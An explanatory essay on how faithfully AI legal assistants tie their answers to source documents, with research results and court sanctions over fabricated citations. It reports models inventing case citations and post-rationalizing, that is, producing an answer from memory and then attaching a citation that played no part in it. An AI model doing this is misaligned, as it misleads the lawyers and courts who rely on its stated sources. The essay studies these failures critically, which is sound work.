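# Faithfulness to source documents in AI assistants for legal work

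## What it means for an answer to be faithful to its sources

AI assistants for legal work answer questions about legal documents, summarize them, or write new text based on them. Most run on a large language model, the kind of software behind ChatGPT. A source document is any text that an answer should be based on, such as a statute, a judgment, a contract, a transcript, or a paper in a client's file. An answer is faithful to its sources when it is drawn from them, matches what they contain, and cites the ones that support it. An answer can meet some of these conditions and fail others. For example, an assistant can give a tenant the right notice period but cite a clause about repairs.

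The State Bar of Texas's *Texas attorneys AI use more than doubled since 2024* (2026) reports that 62% of Texas attorneys use AI, up from 30% two years earlier. Of those users, 63% used ChatGPT, a general chatbot, and 30% used Westlaw/CoCounsel, the most popular product made for lawyers.

### The work

Legal research means finding the law that governs a question. The lawyer looks for authority (a legal source that a court must or may follow, such as a statute or a precedent), checks that it is still good law, reconciles statutes and cases that conflict, and writes an answer that withstands scrutiny. At the start she often does not know which documents matter. *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) contains 413 research questions with model answers, all written by practising attorneys, and each answer draws on about six sources on average. Research is also the most common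 use of AI in law. In Thomson Reuters' *2026 AI in Professional Services Report* (2026), 80% of legal professionals who use generative AI use it for research. The Texas survey also ranks research first, but at 53%. Thomson Reuters sells legal research software, so the ranking is more reliable than the 80% figure.

Document review starts with documents already collected, such as the contracts in a company sale or the emails and transcripts in a lawsuit. The assistant finds clauses, extracts dates and summarizes testimony. Software did some of this work well before language models arrived. In technology-assisted review, lawyers mark a sample of documents as relevant, and a program uses those markings to find similar documents in a much larger set. In the Thomson Reuters survey, 74% of legal users applied generative AI to document review and 73% to summarization. Real files contain drafts, duplicates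 and later amendments, which complicate the task even though, unlike in open research, the answer is either in the file or it isn't.

Drafting covers briefs and memos (59% of legal users), letters (55%) and contracts (49%). A brief cites its sources, but a new contract clause usually doesn't, even if the drafter copied it from an earlier deal, so a reader may not be able to tell where it came from. Errors in the earlier research or review also carry over into the draft.

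### The software

A large language model is a program that predicts text. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025), written for judges in England and Wales, describes such models as learning to "predict the next best word or part of a word" from enormous quantities of text. Given a question, the model assigns a probability to every word fragment that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. This process does not involve looking anything up. When a model writes its own citations, it generates them the same way, so it can produce "clause 31" as easily as "clause 14", whether or not the lease has 31 clauses.

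*Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (Augenstein, 2026) distinguishes parametric knowledge from contextual knowledge, the text supplied with a question. Parametric knowledge, or model memory, is what a model learned in training and is stored in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. It contains no pages to consult, it goes out of date, and retraining a model to correct it is expensive. In tests by Drozdov and colleagues on legal questions, the best of thirteen models without search tools, Claude Opus 4.8, answered 8.7% of the questions fully correctly, against 42.9% with tools. On partial credit, it scored 63.0% without tools and 85.4% with them. So a model's memory holds a good deal of law, but seldom all that a complete answer needs. Memory still affects answers when documents are supplied, and Augenstein reports that models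 often ignore text that conflicts with what they learned in training.

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) gives a model documents to consult when it answers a question. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) compare it to an open-book exam. Asked for the year of *Brown v. Board of Education*, a model without RAG answers from memory, while a RAG system first finds the case in a legal database and gives the record to the model with the question. A common design splits the collection into passages and converts each passage, as well as the question, into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning. The system then picks the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's and gives them to the model, which writes the answer.

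Similarity in meaning is a poor guide to whether a text is in force. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) gives the example of a policy amended from "30 days" to "60 days". Both versions are almost equally similar to a question about the deadline, so searching by similarity alone doesn't show which one is in force. According to *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (2026), legal AI without retrieval invented citations outright, whereas legal AI with retrieval tends to cite real documents that are out of date or structurally incomplete.

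Newer assistants search repeatedly before answering. Drozdov and colleagues tested agents, which are models that choose their own next step. These agents could search the web and case law, open and store judgments, and query the stored text. Claude Opus 4.8 averaged about 29 such tool calls per question. An agent can therefore collect far more material than a single search would, but the model can still draw on both the documents and its own memory when it writes the answer.

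### Four properties of one answer

Suppose a tenant asks how much notice she must give before moving out. Her file contains the signed lease, which requires 45 days in clause 14, and a superseded earlier draft that requires the same. Assume no statute overrides the lease. The assistant answers "45 days".

The answer is correct because the signed lease binds her and requires 45 days. Whether an answer is correct does not depend on what the assistant cites.

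The answer is also grounded, meaning that the documents given to the model support it. A grounded answer can still be wrong if the model was given the wrong documents. If the landlord and tenant had later agreed on 60 days and nobody had filed the amendment, "45 days" would be grounded but wrong. If there were no amendment and the model had guessed "45 days" without being given any documents, the answer would be correct but ungrounded. *CanLegalRAGBench* (2026), a test on Canadian case law, scored groundedness and accuracy separately in a condition where models were given the relevant documents and didn't have to search for them. A Gemini model's answers scored 0.78 for groundedness and 0.58 for accuracy, and a Qwen model's scored 0.75 and 0.58.

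A citation is supported when its source exists and backs up the statement that cites it. This is narrower than grounding, because it concerns the clause the assistant points to, not the whole file. Drozdov and colleagues found that 4.3% of runs met every criterion for the answer but failed the source check, because a link was dead or led to something other than the claimed authority.

Finally, a citation is faithful when the cited document both supports the statement and influenced what the model wrote. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes this from support alone, because a model can cite a document that supports its statement without having used that document to write it.

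Here are five ways for the assistant to arrive at the same "45 days":

| What the assistant does | Correct answer | Grounded answer | Supported citation | Faithful citation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the figure from the signed lease and cites clause 14 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Takes the figure from the superseded draft and cites the draft | Yes | Yes | In wording, not in law | No, for want of legal support |
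| Cites clause 9 of the signed lease, which deals with repairs | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Cites clause 31, which does not exist | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Produces the figure from memory, then attaches clause 14 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The tenant gets the right number every time, and the file supports it. A test that scored only whether the answer was correct, or only whether it agreed with the file, would give all five full marks.

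If an answer quotes a draft lease that the parties later replaced, a program that compares wording would accept the citation because the words match. But the draft never bound anybody, so it cannot establish what the tenant owes. Magesh and colleagues define grounding as a lawyer would. They call an answer misgrounded if it cites documents from the wrong jurisdiction, even though computer scientists would call it grounded as long as it stuck to the documents supplied. The computer scientists' definition suits someone testing the language model alone, who should not blame it for a bad search. The lawyer's definition suits someone who pays for the whole product and has little reason to care which component failed. In what follows, "grounded" has the computer scientists' meaning, and whether a source has legal force is treated as a question about the citation.

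The repairs clause and the invented clause fail the same test, but the invented clause is easier to catch. The tenant's lawyer looks for clause 31, finds that the lease ends before it, and knows something is wrong. Clause 9 exists, so she has to read it, which takes a minute. Checking case law can take much longer, as Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt (2026) point out in *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI*, because the reader must open the judgment, work out whether the passage is part of the ruling or a non-binding remark, decide whether it is relevant and still valid, and compare it with the assistant's claim. Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial*, a plain-language account of the Magesh study, suggests that such misgrounded answers may be more pernicious than invented cases, because readers are inclined to trust a source that looks authoritative even when it doesn't support the claim.

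An assistant may also answer from memory. The model has presumably never seen this tenant's lease in training, but it has seen many others, and if 45 days is a usual term in them, the model may produce that figure without using clause 14. The assistant then finds a clause that agrees and cites it, which Wallat and colleagues call post-rationalization. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) describes the same possibility, a citation that is plausible or even correct but played no part in producing the answer. The result looks identical to the faithful answer in the first row of the table, with the same figure and clause number. One way to look for a difference is to change the term to 60 days in both the lease and the draft, then ask again. If the assistant still answers "45 days", its answer did not depend on clause 14.

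### Two words with several meanings

Researchers do not agree on what "faithfulness" means. Much of the work on RAG uses it to mean that an answer agrees with the document it cites, which is support in the sense above. Researchers who study how models explain themselves call an explanation faithful if it reflects how the model actually reached its output, and Wallat and colleagues apply that meaning to citations. *A review of faithfulness metrics for hallucination assessment in Large Language Models* (2025) defines it as alignment with "the ground truth or source material". These two can conflict, as they do for the tenant with the unfiled amendment, where the correct figure is 60 days but the source material gives 45. *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025), a survey of model errors, defines a faithfulness failure as a response that departs from the user's instructions, so a page of accurate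 advice would count as one if the tenant had asked for a single line.

The meaning of "hallucination" has changed even more. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces the term to machine translation, where it meant output unrelated to the text being translated. Summarization researchers then used it for anything the source did not support, even if it was true. As models improved, it came to mean fluent statements that are factually wrong. In the paper's example, a model is given a passage that says Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. Asked where he lives, the model replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A summarization researcher might call that a hallucination, but a researcher on general question answering might not. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) calls departures from the source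 "faithfulness" hallucinations and factual errors "factuality" hallucinations, and notes that other papers classify them differently.

Some researchers want "hallucination" to cover only confident errors. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) argue in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* that a response such as "I don't know" is not a hallucination. They audited papers with "hallucination" in the title at five major conferences and found that 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of the 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 agreed that hallucination should be distinguished from expressed uncertainty, and four had done so in their own work.

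What a vendor's promise means to someone buying a legal tool depends on how "hallucination" is defined. Magesh and colleagues count an answer as hallucinated if it is incorrect or misgrounded, which includes the answer "45 days, clause 9". They found that one Thomson Reuters executive apparently used the word only for invented cases, statutes or regulations. By that standard, citing the repairs clause is not a hallucination. Another executive at the company defined hallucinations as responses that sound plausible but are completely false. LexisNexis advertised "linked hallucination-free legal citations", a claim that Magesh and colleagues accept only in the narrow sense that the links lead to real documents. The guidance for judges in England and Wales uses the phrase "incorrect or misleading results", which is broad enough to cover nearly anything.

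From here on, "faithfulness to sources" means that an answer matches the documents, cites those that support it, and came from them. "Faithful citation" has the narrower meaning given in the lease example. "Hallucination" appears only where a study, court or company uses the word, and it keeps the meaning it has there.

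## Why lawyers need the source as well as the answer

In law, a source often makes an answer true, as well as being the way to find it. A tenant's notice period is 45 days because clause 14 of her signed lease sets it, and if the clause had a different number, the right answer would be different too. An atlas, by contrast, is only evidence of a mountain's height, which would be the same even if the atlas were wrong. A lawyer who has the answer without the source lacks the reason a court would have for accepting it.

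### What a source does in law

Judges must apply the statutes in force and follow the precedents of the courts above them. They may also follow a decision from another state if they find its reasoning persuasive. So "a landlord must return the deposit within 30 days" carries little weight with a judge until the lawyer names the statute or case behind it. The lawyer also needs the source's date, because legislatures amend statutes, and a decision's later treatment (what courts and legislatures have done to it since), because a higher court may have reversed it or a new statute may have made it obsolete.

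Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 11, which governs what lawyers file in US federal trial courts, has changed since the US Supreme Court interpreted it in *Pavelic & LeFlore v. Marvel Entertainment Group* (1989). The Court held that the rule allowed sanctions against the individual lawyer who signed an offending paper, but not against her firm. The current text, reprinted in *Rules and Laws for Civil Actions* (2025), lets a court order "an attorney, law firm, or party" to justify its conduct. An assistant that cited *Pavelic* today to show that firms cannot be sanctioned under the rule would be wrong, even though the decision is real and the assistant summarized it accurately.

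It also takes legal knowledge to see what a case is authority for, because the legal point often has little to do with the subject matter of the dispute. *Donoghue v Stevenson* was about a woman who fell ill after drinking ginger beer with a decomposed snail in it. Butler and Butler (2026) observe in *Legal RAG Bench*, a test of legal RAG systems, that judges around the world still cite the case on points unrelated to snails or ginger beer. A reader who judged relevance by subject matter could reject a good citation to it, or accept a bad one because the facts looked similar.

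Lawyers made such mistakes long before they had AI. *Persuasion Through Candor*, a 2019 article about appeals, says that lawyers "with alarming frequency" cite reversed decisions, quote dissents without marking them as dissents, replace key words with ellipses and overstate what a court held. A dissent is the opinion of a judge who was outvoted, so an unmarked quotation from one presents as law a view the court rejected. In all these examples the case exists, so searching for its name would not reveal the mistake.

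Lawyers can use even fewer sources on appeal. An appeal court works from the record, which consists of the papers, exhibits and transcripts from the court below, and does not usually hear witnesses again. Suppose a driver's appeal depends on whether a traffic light was red. A newspaper photograph may prove that it was, but the appeal court will normally disregard the photograph if nobody put it in evidence at the trial. The lawyer needs the transcript page on which a witness described the light, so an assistant that took the fact from the newspaper would not help with the brief, even though the fact was correct. There is a narrow exception for facts that nobody could reasonably dispute, such as the day of the week on which a date fell.

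A contract dispute often depends on the signed text in much the same way. Many American contracts contain a clause making the signed document the whole agreement. Under the parol evidence rule, a court will then generally not let an earlier draft or conversation contradict that document. This rules out the superseded draft in the tenant's file. The draft might still be useful if clause 14 were ambiguous, since many courts look at negotiations to work out what an unclear term meant. But the lawyer would then be citing it as evidence of what the parties discussed rather than what they agreed.

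### What the written rules require

Under Rule 11(b), a lawyer who presents a paper to a federal court certifies several things about it to the best of her knowledge and belief, "formed after an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", in the text that Counsel Stack reproduces. A litigant without a lawyer certifies the same things. The paper must have no improper purpose, such as harassment or delay. Its legal contentions must be "warranted by existing law" or by a nonfrivolous argument for changing it, as quoted in *Rule 11 Sanctions*. Its factual contentions must have evidence behind them, or be likely to get it. A lawyer who never looked into her claims can break the rule even if she sincerely believes them, so "don't lie to me" rule, the name Florida Justice uses in a plain-English summary, is too narrow.

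Rule 11(b) does not mention citations, and a lawyer who states the law correctly but cites the wrong case has still made a contention that existing law supports. But the rule also requires her to make a reasonable inquiry. She would presumably have noticed the problem if she had opened the case, so the bad citation is evidence that she didn't.

The American Bar Association's Model Rule 3.3 covers candour towards the court, and each state adopts its own version of the model rules. Under paragraph (a)(1), as Bradford Tax Institute's *Rule 3.3* prints it, a lawyer must not knowingly "make a false statement of fact or law to a tribunal", and she must correct any false statement of material fact or law that she has already made. Nebraska Judicial Branch's *§ 3-503.3. Candor toward the tribunal* has the same wording. A brief that cites a case for something the case does not hold contains a false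 statement about that case, even if the legal proposition is true. An honest mistake does not break the rule, because the lawyer must act "knowingly", but once she discovers the mistake she may have to correct it. *Appellate Lawyers and the Truth* notes that the duties in the Model Rule override a lawyer's duty of confidentiality. According to the comment that the D.C. Bar publishes, the District of Columbia instead puts confidentiality first, so a lawyer there need not correct a statement if she would have to reveal a client's protected confidences to do it.

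Paragraph (a)(2) requires a lawyer to disclose authority that hurts her own client if it comes from the controlling jurisdiction, is directly adverse, is known to her, and has not already been disclosed by the other side. ABA Journal's *Lawyers have a duty to disclose adverse legal authority* gives the example of a lawyer who finds such a case, sees that her opponent has missed it, and must cite it anyway. To apply the rule, she must know which court decided a case and whether that court binds the one she is in. A bare statement of the law includes neither fact, even if it is accurate. An accurate statement with a good citation still doesn't show her what other authority exists. Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, a study of New York's rules on AI in court, points out that a missing authority leaves no trace in the output, so a lawyer can find it only by redoing the research.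 Because the duty covers only authority she knows about, if an assistant overlooks an adverse case, she may comply fully with the rule while the judge remains unaware of the case.

Federal Rule of Appellate Procedure 28 comes closest to a plain demand for sources. An appellant's brief must give her contentions and the reasons for them, "with citations to the authorities, statutes, and parts of the record relied on". The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, quoted that wording in a 1997 decision excerpted by Alexi, a legal research vendor. The requirement now has a different paragraph number but is much the same. In the 1997 case, the court found that the brief did not comply with Rule 28 and treated the appellants' claims as abandoned, so an appellant can lose a point without any judge deciding whether she was right.

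### Checking, luck and responsibility

The most practical reason to insist on sources is that other people have to check the answer. An opponent looks for weak points in a brief, and a judge wants to know whether she can rely on it. Rule 11 relies partly on opponents to do this checking. According to Florida Justice, a lawyer who thinks the other side's paper breaks the rule must serve her motion for sanctions 21 days before filing it, which gives the other side time to withdraw or correct the paper.

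Good citations make legal work much faster to check. Suppose a brief makes 30 legal points, and checking each one takes five minutes if the reader can open the right passage but 45 minutes if they have to find the authority from scratch. Checking the whole brief would take two and a half hours with good citations and more than 22 without them. The opposing lawyer and the judge's clerk would face the same difference. A wrong citation is worse than a missing one, because the reader spends five minutes discovering that it is wrong and then another 45 finding the right authority. Karnatak and colleagues argue that, in professional work generally, it is not enough for AI systems to supply citations unless users can also tell whether the source supports the specific claim, and how strongly.

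This argument shows that an answer should come with a source that supports it. Lawyers sometimes want it to justify more, but it has no bearing on how the assistant arrived at the answer. If the assistant produced "45 days" from memory and then attached clause 14, the landlord's lawyer could open clause 14 and confirm the figure as easily as if the assistant had read it there.

Lawyers need to know where an answer came from because that affects whether the next answer will be right. Suppose a company is buying 200 rented flats and its lawyer asks an assistant for the notice period in each lease. In 180 of them it is the usual 45 days, and in the other 20 the tenants negotiated something else. An assistant that answers "45 days" every time without reading the leases is right 90% of the time, but it gets all 20 unusual leases wrong, and finding those is the reason for the review. Even its 180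 correct answers are right only by luck, because it would have given the same answers if those leases had been different.

If a lawyer checks every answer against the right document, it makes little difference whether the assistant used that document. Where the lease gives 60 days, she will open the cited clause, see 60 and correct the answer. The argument from luck applies to the answers nobody checks. In a review of 200 leases, that may be most of them, because a lawyer who had to read every clause would save little time by using the assistant. If she samples 20 leases at random, she can expect to find about two of the unusual ones, and may find none.

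An answer from memory can be more than a guess. A model that learned the 21-day period in Rule 11 from thousands of documents may give it correctly every time. But the answer stays correct only as long as the rule stays the same. Rule-makers did change Rule 11 after *Pavelic*, and a model trained on much text from before a change and little from after it could keep giving the old answer with no outward sign of error. Memory is most reliable for famous, stable rules and least reliable for a client's own contract, which the model has never seen.

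A third argument is that a lawyer is personally responsible for what she signs and cannot pass that responsibility on to whoever, or whatever, produced the draft. In *Business Guides, Inc. v. Chromatic Communications Enterprises, Inc* (1991), the Supreme Court treated a signature as a sign that the paper has merit, and the signer's responsibility as personal and nondelegable. The Court was applying an earlier wording of Rule 11, but the present wording is if anything broader, because a lawyer also certifies a paper by "later advocating" it. A lawyer who argues in court from a colleague's brief therefore takes on responsibility for its contents. Similarly, under the D.C. comment on candour, a lawyer may make an assertion of her own only if she knows it is true or believes it is true after a reasonably diligent inquiry.

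The sanctions follow the same division of labour. Rule 11(c) allows a court to order a penalty, payment of the other side's legal fees or a nonmonetary step, limited to what is enough to deter a repetition. But the court may not impose a monetary sanction on a represented client for an unwarranted legal contention under Rule 11(b)(2), so any monetary sanction for a baseless legal argument falls on the lawyer. That seems fair, since the client hired the lawyer because she couldn't judge the law herself.

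Strictly, the assistant doesn't have to supply the source. The lawyer needs a basis for what she signs by the time she signs it, and she can find that basis herself. If an assistant tells her, without a citation, that the limitation period is three years, and she then looks up the statute, reads it and cites it, she has done what the rules require. Because of her responsibility for what she signs, she still has reason to want sources from the assistant. They shorten an inquiry she has to make anyway, though a citation adds nothing to that inquiry if she copies it without opening the source.

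### Whether it matters more that an answer can be checked than that it is true

Butler and Butler's claim goes further than any of these arguments. They write that being able to verify a legal conclusion is often as important as the conclusion being true, "if not more so". They reason that a verifiable conclusion can always be proved false if it is untrue, but an unverifiable one can never be proved true, even if it is. They therefore count an answer that the retrieved passages don't support as a hallucination even if it is correct. Both work for Isaacus, which sells a search model for legal text. Their main finding, that search quality matters most, suits the company's business, but their argument about verifiability doesn't depend on that finding.

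The second half of the reasoning is true by definition, since nobody can prove a claim that nobody can verify. But an answer without support in the passages a model received can usually still be verified. Someone who receives "45 days" with a citation to the repairs clause can read the rest of the lease and find clause 14. Butler and Butler allow for this when they write that ungrounded answers are impossible to verify "on their own". That qualifier makes the claim correct, but also makes it a claim about how much work verification takes. The reader can still establish the truth, but she has to do the research she hoped the assistant had done.

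A lawyer who opens a cited case may find that it does not support the proposition, but the proposition could still be true because of another case. Some correct answers cannot be supported by any single document. If a lawyer asks whether any court in her state has ever enforced a certain kind of clause, the true answer may be that none has, and the only way to verify that is to search and find nothing. Lawyers ask such questions all the time, and a strict requirement to cite a supporting passage would rule out the correct answer.

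An error that is easy to check also does just as much damage if nobody checks it. If the amendment extending the notice period to 60 days is missing from the tenant's file, the answer "45 days, clause 14" is easy to verify against the file but wrong. If she relies on it and leaves after 45 days, she still owes 15 days' rent. For a client who is about to act, whether the answer is true matters more than how easy it is to check.

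In court, whether an answer can be verified can matter more than whether it is right. A judge hears conflicting accounts from two sides and has no independent way to know the right answer, so she has to rely mostly on what she can verify. The appellants in the Ninth Circuit case may have been entirely right. Butler and Butler's claim is persuasive for a brief in a contested case, but overstated as a general description of legal work.

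### When a correct answer may be enough

Some legal work is never filed in court, sent to a client or signed. For example, a lawyer who knows nothing about maritime law and has a meeting in an hour may ask an assistant which doctrines usually matter when a ship's cargo arrives damaged. She wants to know what to read, so a roughly correct answer is enough, and she can find the sources to cite later. However, a partial answer is riskier than it looks, because she may never research a doctrine that the assistant left out.

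Brainstorming requires even less. A lawyer preparing for a hearing might ask for ten objections the other side could raise, discard seven as silly, and prepare replies to the other three. The list doesn't need a source, and most of it doesn't even need to be correct. Much the same is true when she already half knows the answer, such as the name of a case she read last year, because she will recognize it when she sees it.

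Professional guidance allows for such differences. Under the ABA's Formal Opinion 512, as Williams quotes it, how much a lawyer must check depends on the tool and the task. The New York courts' interim policy for judges and staff treats general-purpose AI tools as unsuitable for legal research and writing, because they may invent citations, but treats translation and transcription tools as less sensitive. Karnatak and colleagues also consider their standard less applicable to outputs that serve only as low-stakes data points.

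Putting translation and transcription on the lenient side is a little odd, because although they involve no citations, the whole task is to be faithful to a source. A transcript that has "I did sign it" where the witness said "I didn't sign it" reverses the testimony, and if it enters the record, an appeal court may rely on it. These tasks are easier because the source is never in doubt, so anyone who suspects a mistake knows what to check it against.

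Lawyers need the source because an answer requested for one task may be reused in another. A paragraph that a lawyer requested in the morning for her own background can be in a draft memo by the afternoon and in a brief by the end of the week. Its wording doesn't show that she never meant anyone to rely on it. The source would have been easy to keep at the start, when it seemed unnecessary, but now someone has to go back and find it.

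### What lawyers say they require

The rules set out what lawyers owe to courts, but not what lawyers want from software. The 2025 and 2026 surveys that Williams cites mostly count users, and none shows how many lawyers would turn down a correct answer because it lacked a source. In one, the share of legal professionals using generative AI rose from 14% to 26% in 2025. A later survey put use across whole organizations at roughly 40% in 2026. A 2026 survey of in-house legal leaders is a little more relevant. It found that 83% of them could not measure whether their spending on AI was working, and that the leading obstacle for those who had not adopted it was uncertainty about which tools are useful for legal work. Williams gives these figures without sample sizes.

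Among the Texas attorneys who use AI, twice as many reported using ChatGPT as Westlaw/CoCounsel, a product built around a legal database. This may mean that they don't care much about sources, but they may equally be using ChatGPT for letters and first ideas and the database for anything they intend to cite.

In an opinion piece for Above the Law, Nicole Stone, a product director at the legal publisher Wolters Kluwer and a former practising attorney, writes that law firms evaluating an AI tool nearly always ask how fast it is, whether its citations look right and whether it can draft something usable in under a minute. She thinks they should first ask whether it will report that it has no answer. She expects practising attorneys to value a tool that sometimes reports having no source, even though it makes for a weaker sales demonstration. When she practised, her greatest fear was missing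 something critical, and she writes that it would have helped to know when there was no reputable authority to cite. Wolters Kluwer sells legal content and AI products, so her article is partly an advertisement for the kind of tool she describes. But her account of what firms ask is perhaps more credible, because it is less convenient for a seller of vetted content.

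## How courts treat a correct statement of law with a false citation

Several people who cited nonexistent cases have told the judge that the law they stated was right anyway. American and English judges have repeatedly rejected this excuse, although they differ on whether it should affect the penalty. If courts accepted the excuse, a correct answer with a wrong source would be a minor fault in legal work.

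### Withers v. City of Aberdeen

In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi issued a sanctions order in a dispute between a lawyer and a city over legal fees. Both sides had cited cases that AI tools had made up, four in the city's briefs and two in Withers's brief. None of the four lawyers involved noticed, and the court discovered this when it tried to look the cases up.

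Kathryn Williams, the Texas lawyer who wrote the city's briefs, had used research software that was fairly new to her firm. She told the court that its designer had built it for the states where the firm usually practised, which did not include Mississippi. When this concerned Judge Sharion Aycock, Williams said that Mississippi was within the firm's region after all. The firm's policy required her to check the software's output, and she had not done so. In a written motion, she denied breaking Rule 11, arguing that the legal propositions in her briefs were correct. She dropped the denial at the hearing but still stressed that she had not misstated any law. Michael Berman sums up her position as "no harm, no foul" in *Is it OK if “Actual Authorities” Support the “Bogus” Proposition*.

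Aycock did not examine whether the propositions were correct, because she considered this irrelevant. Rule 11 requires a reasonable inquiry before a lawyer signs, and a lawyer who cites a nonexistent case hasn't read it. Courts in that part of the country also apply a "snapshot rule", under which they judge the lawyer's conduct at the moment of signing. That would explain why real cases found afterwards do not help. They may show that the lawyer stated the law correctly, but they played no part in the inquiry before signing.

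Raising the argument also did Williams some harm, because Aycock saw it as an attempt to minimize the violation. She found that this, the two separate filings and the breach of firm policy outweighed the steps Williams had taken to put things right. She fined Williams $3,500 and barred her from appearing in the district for two years. Kathleen Wilson, who wrote the brief for the other side and did not raise the argument, received the same bar, a $2,500 fine and an order to take a course on AI. The $1,000 difference can't be attributed to the argument alone, since Wilson had no firm policy to ignore and, unlike Williams, had not attended courses on AI. The two local lawyers, whose signatures appeared on briefs they had not checked, each had to pay $1,000. Aycock removed all four from the case and referred them for discipline, so both clients needed new lawyers.

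### Johnson v. Dunn and the argument from luck

Aycock took her reasoning from *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), a case in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama. A prisoner was suing Alabama's former corrections commissioner, whose lawyers at Butler Snow filed two routine motions about the exchange of evidence before trial. One partner, Matthew Reeves, wanted support for the propositions that the prisoner's deposition could go ahead while other disputes about evidence were pending and that boilerplate objections are ineffective. In a human form of post-rationalization, he asked ChatGPT for cases to support these propositions and added what it gave him without checking.

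All five citations were bad, but in more than one way. *United States v. Baker* is the name of a real case, but that case concerns a criminal sentence, not depositions. The only *Kelley v. City of Birmingham* that anyone could find was a traffic case from 1939. Another citation's Westlaw number led to a maritime injury case.

The firm then filed corrected briefs citing real authorities and argued that these showed the legal propositions had not been wrong. Judge Anna Manasco refused to take that into account. She called it "a stroke of pure luck" that real cases supported the same points, and said it did not undo the waste the lawyers had caused. She also thought a lighter penalty for being right would encourage lawyers who are "already confident in their legal conclusion" to rely on unverified AI.

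Reeves was an experienced litigator making ordinary points in routine motions, so he was probably right about the law for good reasons rather than by luck. But ChatGPT's citations had nothing to do with his being right, and he had no way of knowing whether they were any good.

Manasco's strongest reason is her point about encouragement. A lawyer has to decide whether to check a citation before she knows what checking would reveal. If she is 95% sure of the law, and courts punish false citations only when the law is also wrong, she can expect to escape punishment 19 times out of 20 without checking. Confident lawyers already have the least reason to check, and leniency when the law is correct would remove most of the reason they have left.

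No written rule clearly covered what the lawyers had done. Rule 11 does not apply to motions about the exchange of evidence, and Alabama's version of Rule 3.3 forbids only knowing falsehoods, while the lawyers had not known that the citations were false. Manasco therefore relied on the court's inherent power, which is its authority over proceedings without any statute or rule. Sanctions under that power require bad faith or something equivalent. She publicly reprimanded Reeves, as well as the lawyer who drafted and filed the motions and the head of their practice group, although those two had not known that ChatGPT was used. She also disqualified all three from the case, referred them to the state bar, and ordered them to give her decision to the clients, opponents and judges in all their pending cases.

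The court did not sanction Butler Snow itself, which had argued that the statements of law its false citations supported were correct. The firm had warned its lawyers about AI since 2023. After the incident, it paid another firm to check more than 2,400 citations in 330 filings. That firm found no other fabricated citations, and no real ones that were irrelevant to the point they were cited for.

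### Ayinde and the "cosmetic errors"

Frederick Ayinde was homeless and had serious kidney disease. He sought judicial review in the High Court in London, asking it to decide whether Haringey council had acted lawfully in failing to house him while it reconsidered his case. In October 2024 a deputy judge ordered the council to house him, and the parties later settled. In February 2025 the council's solicitor wrote that he could not find five of the cases cited in the grounds of claim, which the barrister Sarah Forey had written.

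Ayinde's lawyers replied a month after the first request for copies. They called the problem "cosmetic errors" and suggested that the council would do better to look for authorities for the points itself. Forey had drafted the reply, and the law centre that instructed her sent it almost unchanged.

Unlike the American judges, Mr Justice Ritchie (2025), in *R (Ayinde) v The London Borough of Haringey*, considered whether the law had been stated correctly. The first ground wrongly stated that the council had to house someone waiting for a review, when under the statute it "may". The second ground, that the council had ignored the medical evidence, had a lot of substance. Ritchie called the submission a good one and asked, "Why put a fake case in?" He ordered Forey and the law centre to pay £2,000 each towards the council's costs and had the matter sent to their regulators.

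Ritchie also gave the merits a little weight, which Manasco later refused to do in Alabama. The council had never tried to overturn the order to house Ayinde, which Ritchie considered "not irrelevant" to whether the lawyers should pay, though their misconduct outweighed it. The council then asked him to cancel the £13,500 he had awarded Ayinde's side for the main claim. He leaned towards a compromise, partly because that claim had succeeded.

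Two senior judges heard the matter again that May. Forey still refused to accept that her conduct was improper. She argued that the principles were sound and that other authorities could support them, and she compared the fake cases to the wrong label on a tin containing the right product. Dame Victoria Sharp (2025), in *R (Ayinde) v The London Borough of Haringey*, replied that this "entirely misses the point".

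The analogy between a citation and the label on a tin also fails because a judge relies on the citation to find out what the law is. When Forey offered Ritchie a real case, *Kelly*, in place of one of the fakes, she had no copy to give him, so he could not tell whether it existed or supported her. She later accepted that *Kelly* was about a different subsection of the statute. The substitute would therefore have been a misgrounded citation, and the statement it was meant to support was wrong anyway.

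Nobody has established where the five cases came from. Forey denied using AI for research, but later said she might have picked up AI summaries from an ordinary web search. Sharp thought that either Forey had deliberately included fake cases, or she had used AI and her denial was untrue. Either would be contempt of court. The judges referred Forey to her regulator but decided against contempt proceedings, partly because she was very junior and there were unresolved questions about her supervision.

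Sharp's judgment also describes other people in England who had tried the same defence. In *Harber* (2023), a taxpayer who had given a tribunal nine nonexistent decisions said they didn't see why this mattered, because there must be other decisions to the same effect. In *Olsen* (2025), two people without a lawyer said that established case law still supported the principles behind their fake case. The judge decided "narrowly and somewhat reluctantly" against a contempt summons, because he doubted that a court could be sure they had known the case was fake.

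The defence did worst in *Bandla* (2025), a solicitor's appeal against being struck off. He had cited 25 cases that did not exist, and told the judge that the substance of his points was sound. Mr Justice Fordham was "wholly unpersuaded" and struck out the grounds of appeal as an abuse of process. The appeal failed without a decision on whether the arguments were right, as did the Ninth Circuit appeal in which the appellants' brief lacked proper citations.

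### When the cited source is real

Most of these rulings concern invented sources, like clause 31 of the tenant's lease. Fewer rulings address misgrounded citations, like clause 9, perhaps because they are harder to catch. In *Withers*, *Johnson* and *Ayinde*, someone discovered the problem after searching for a case and not finding it.

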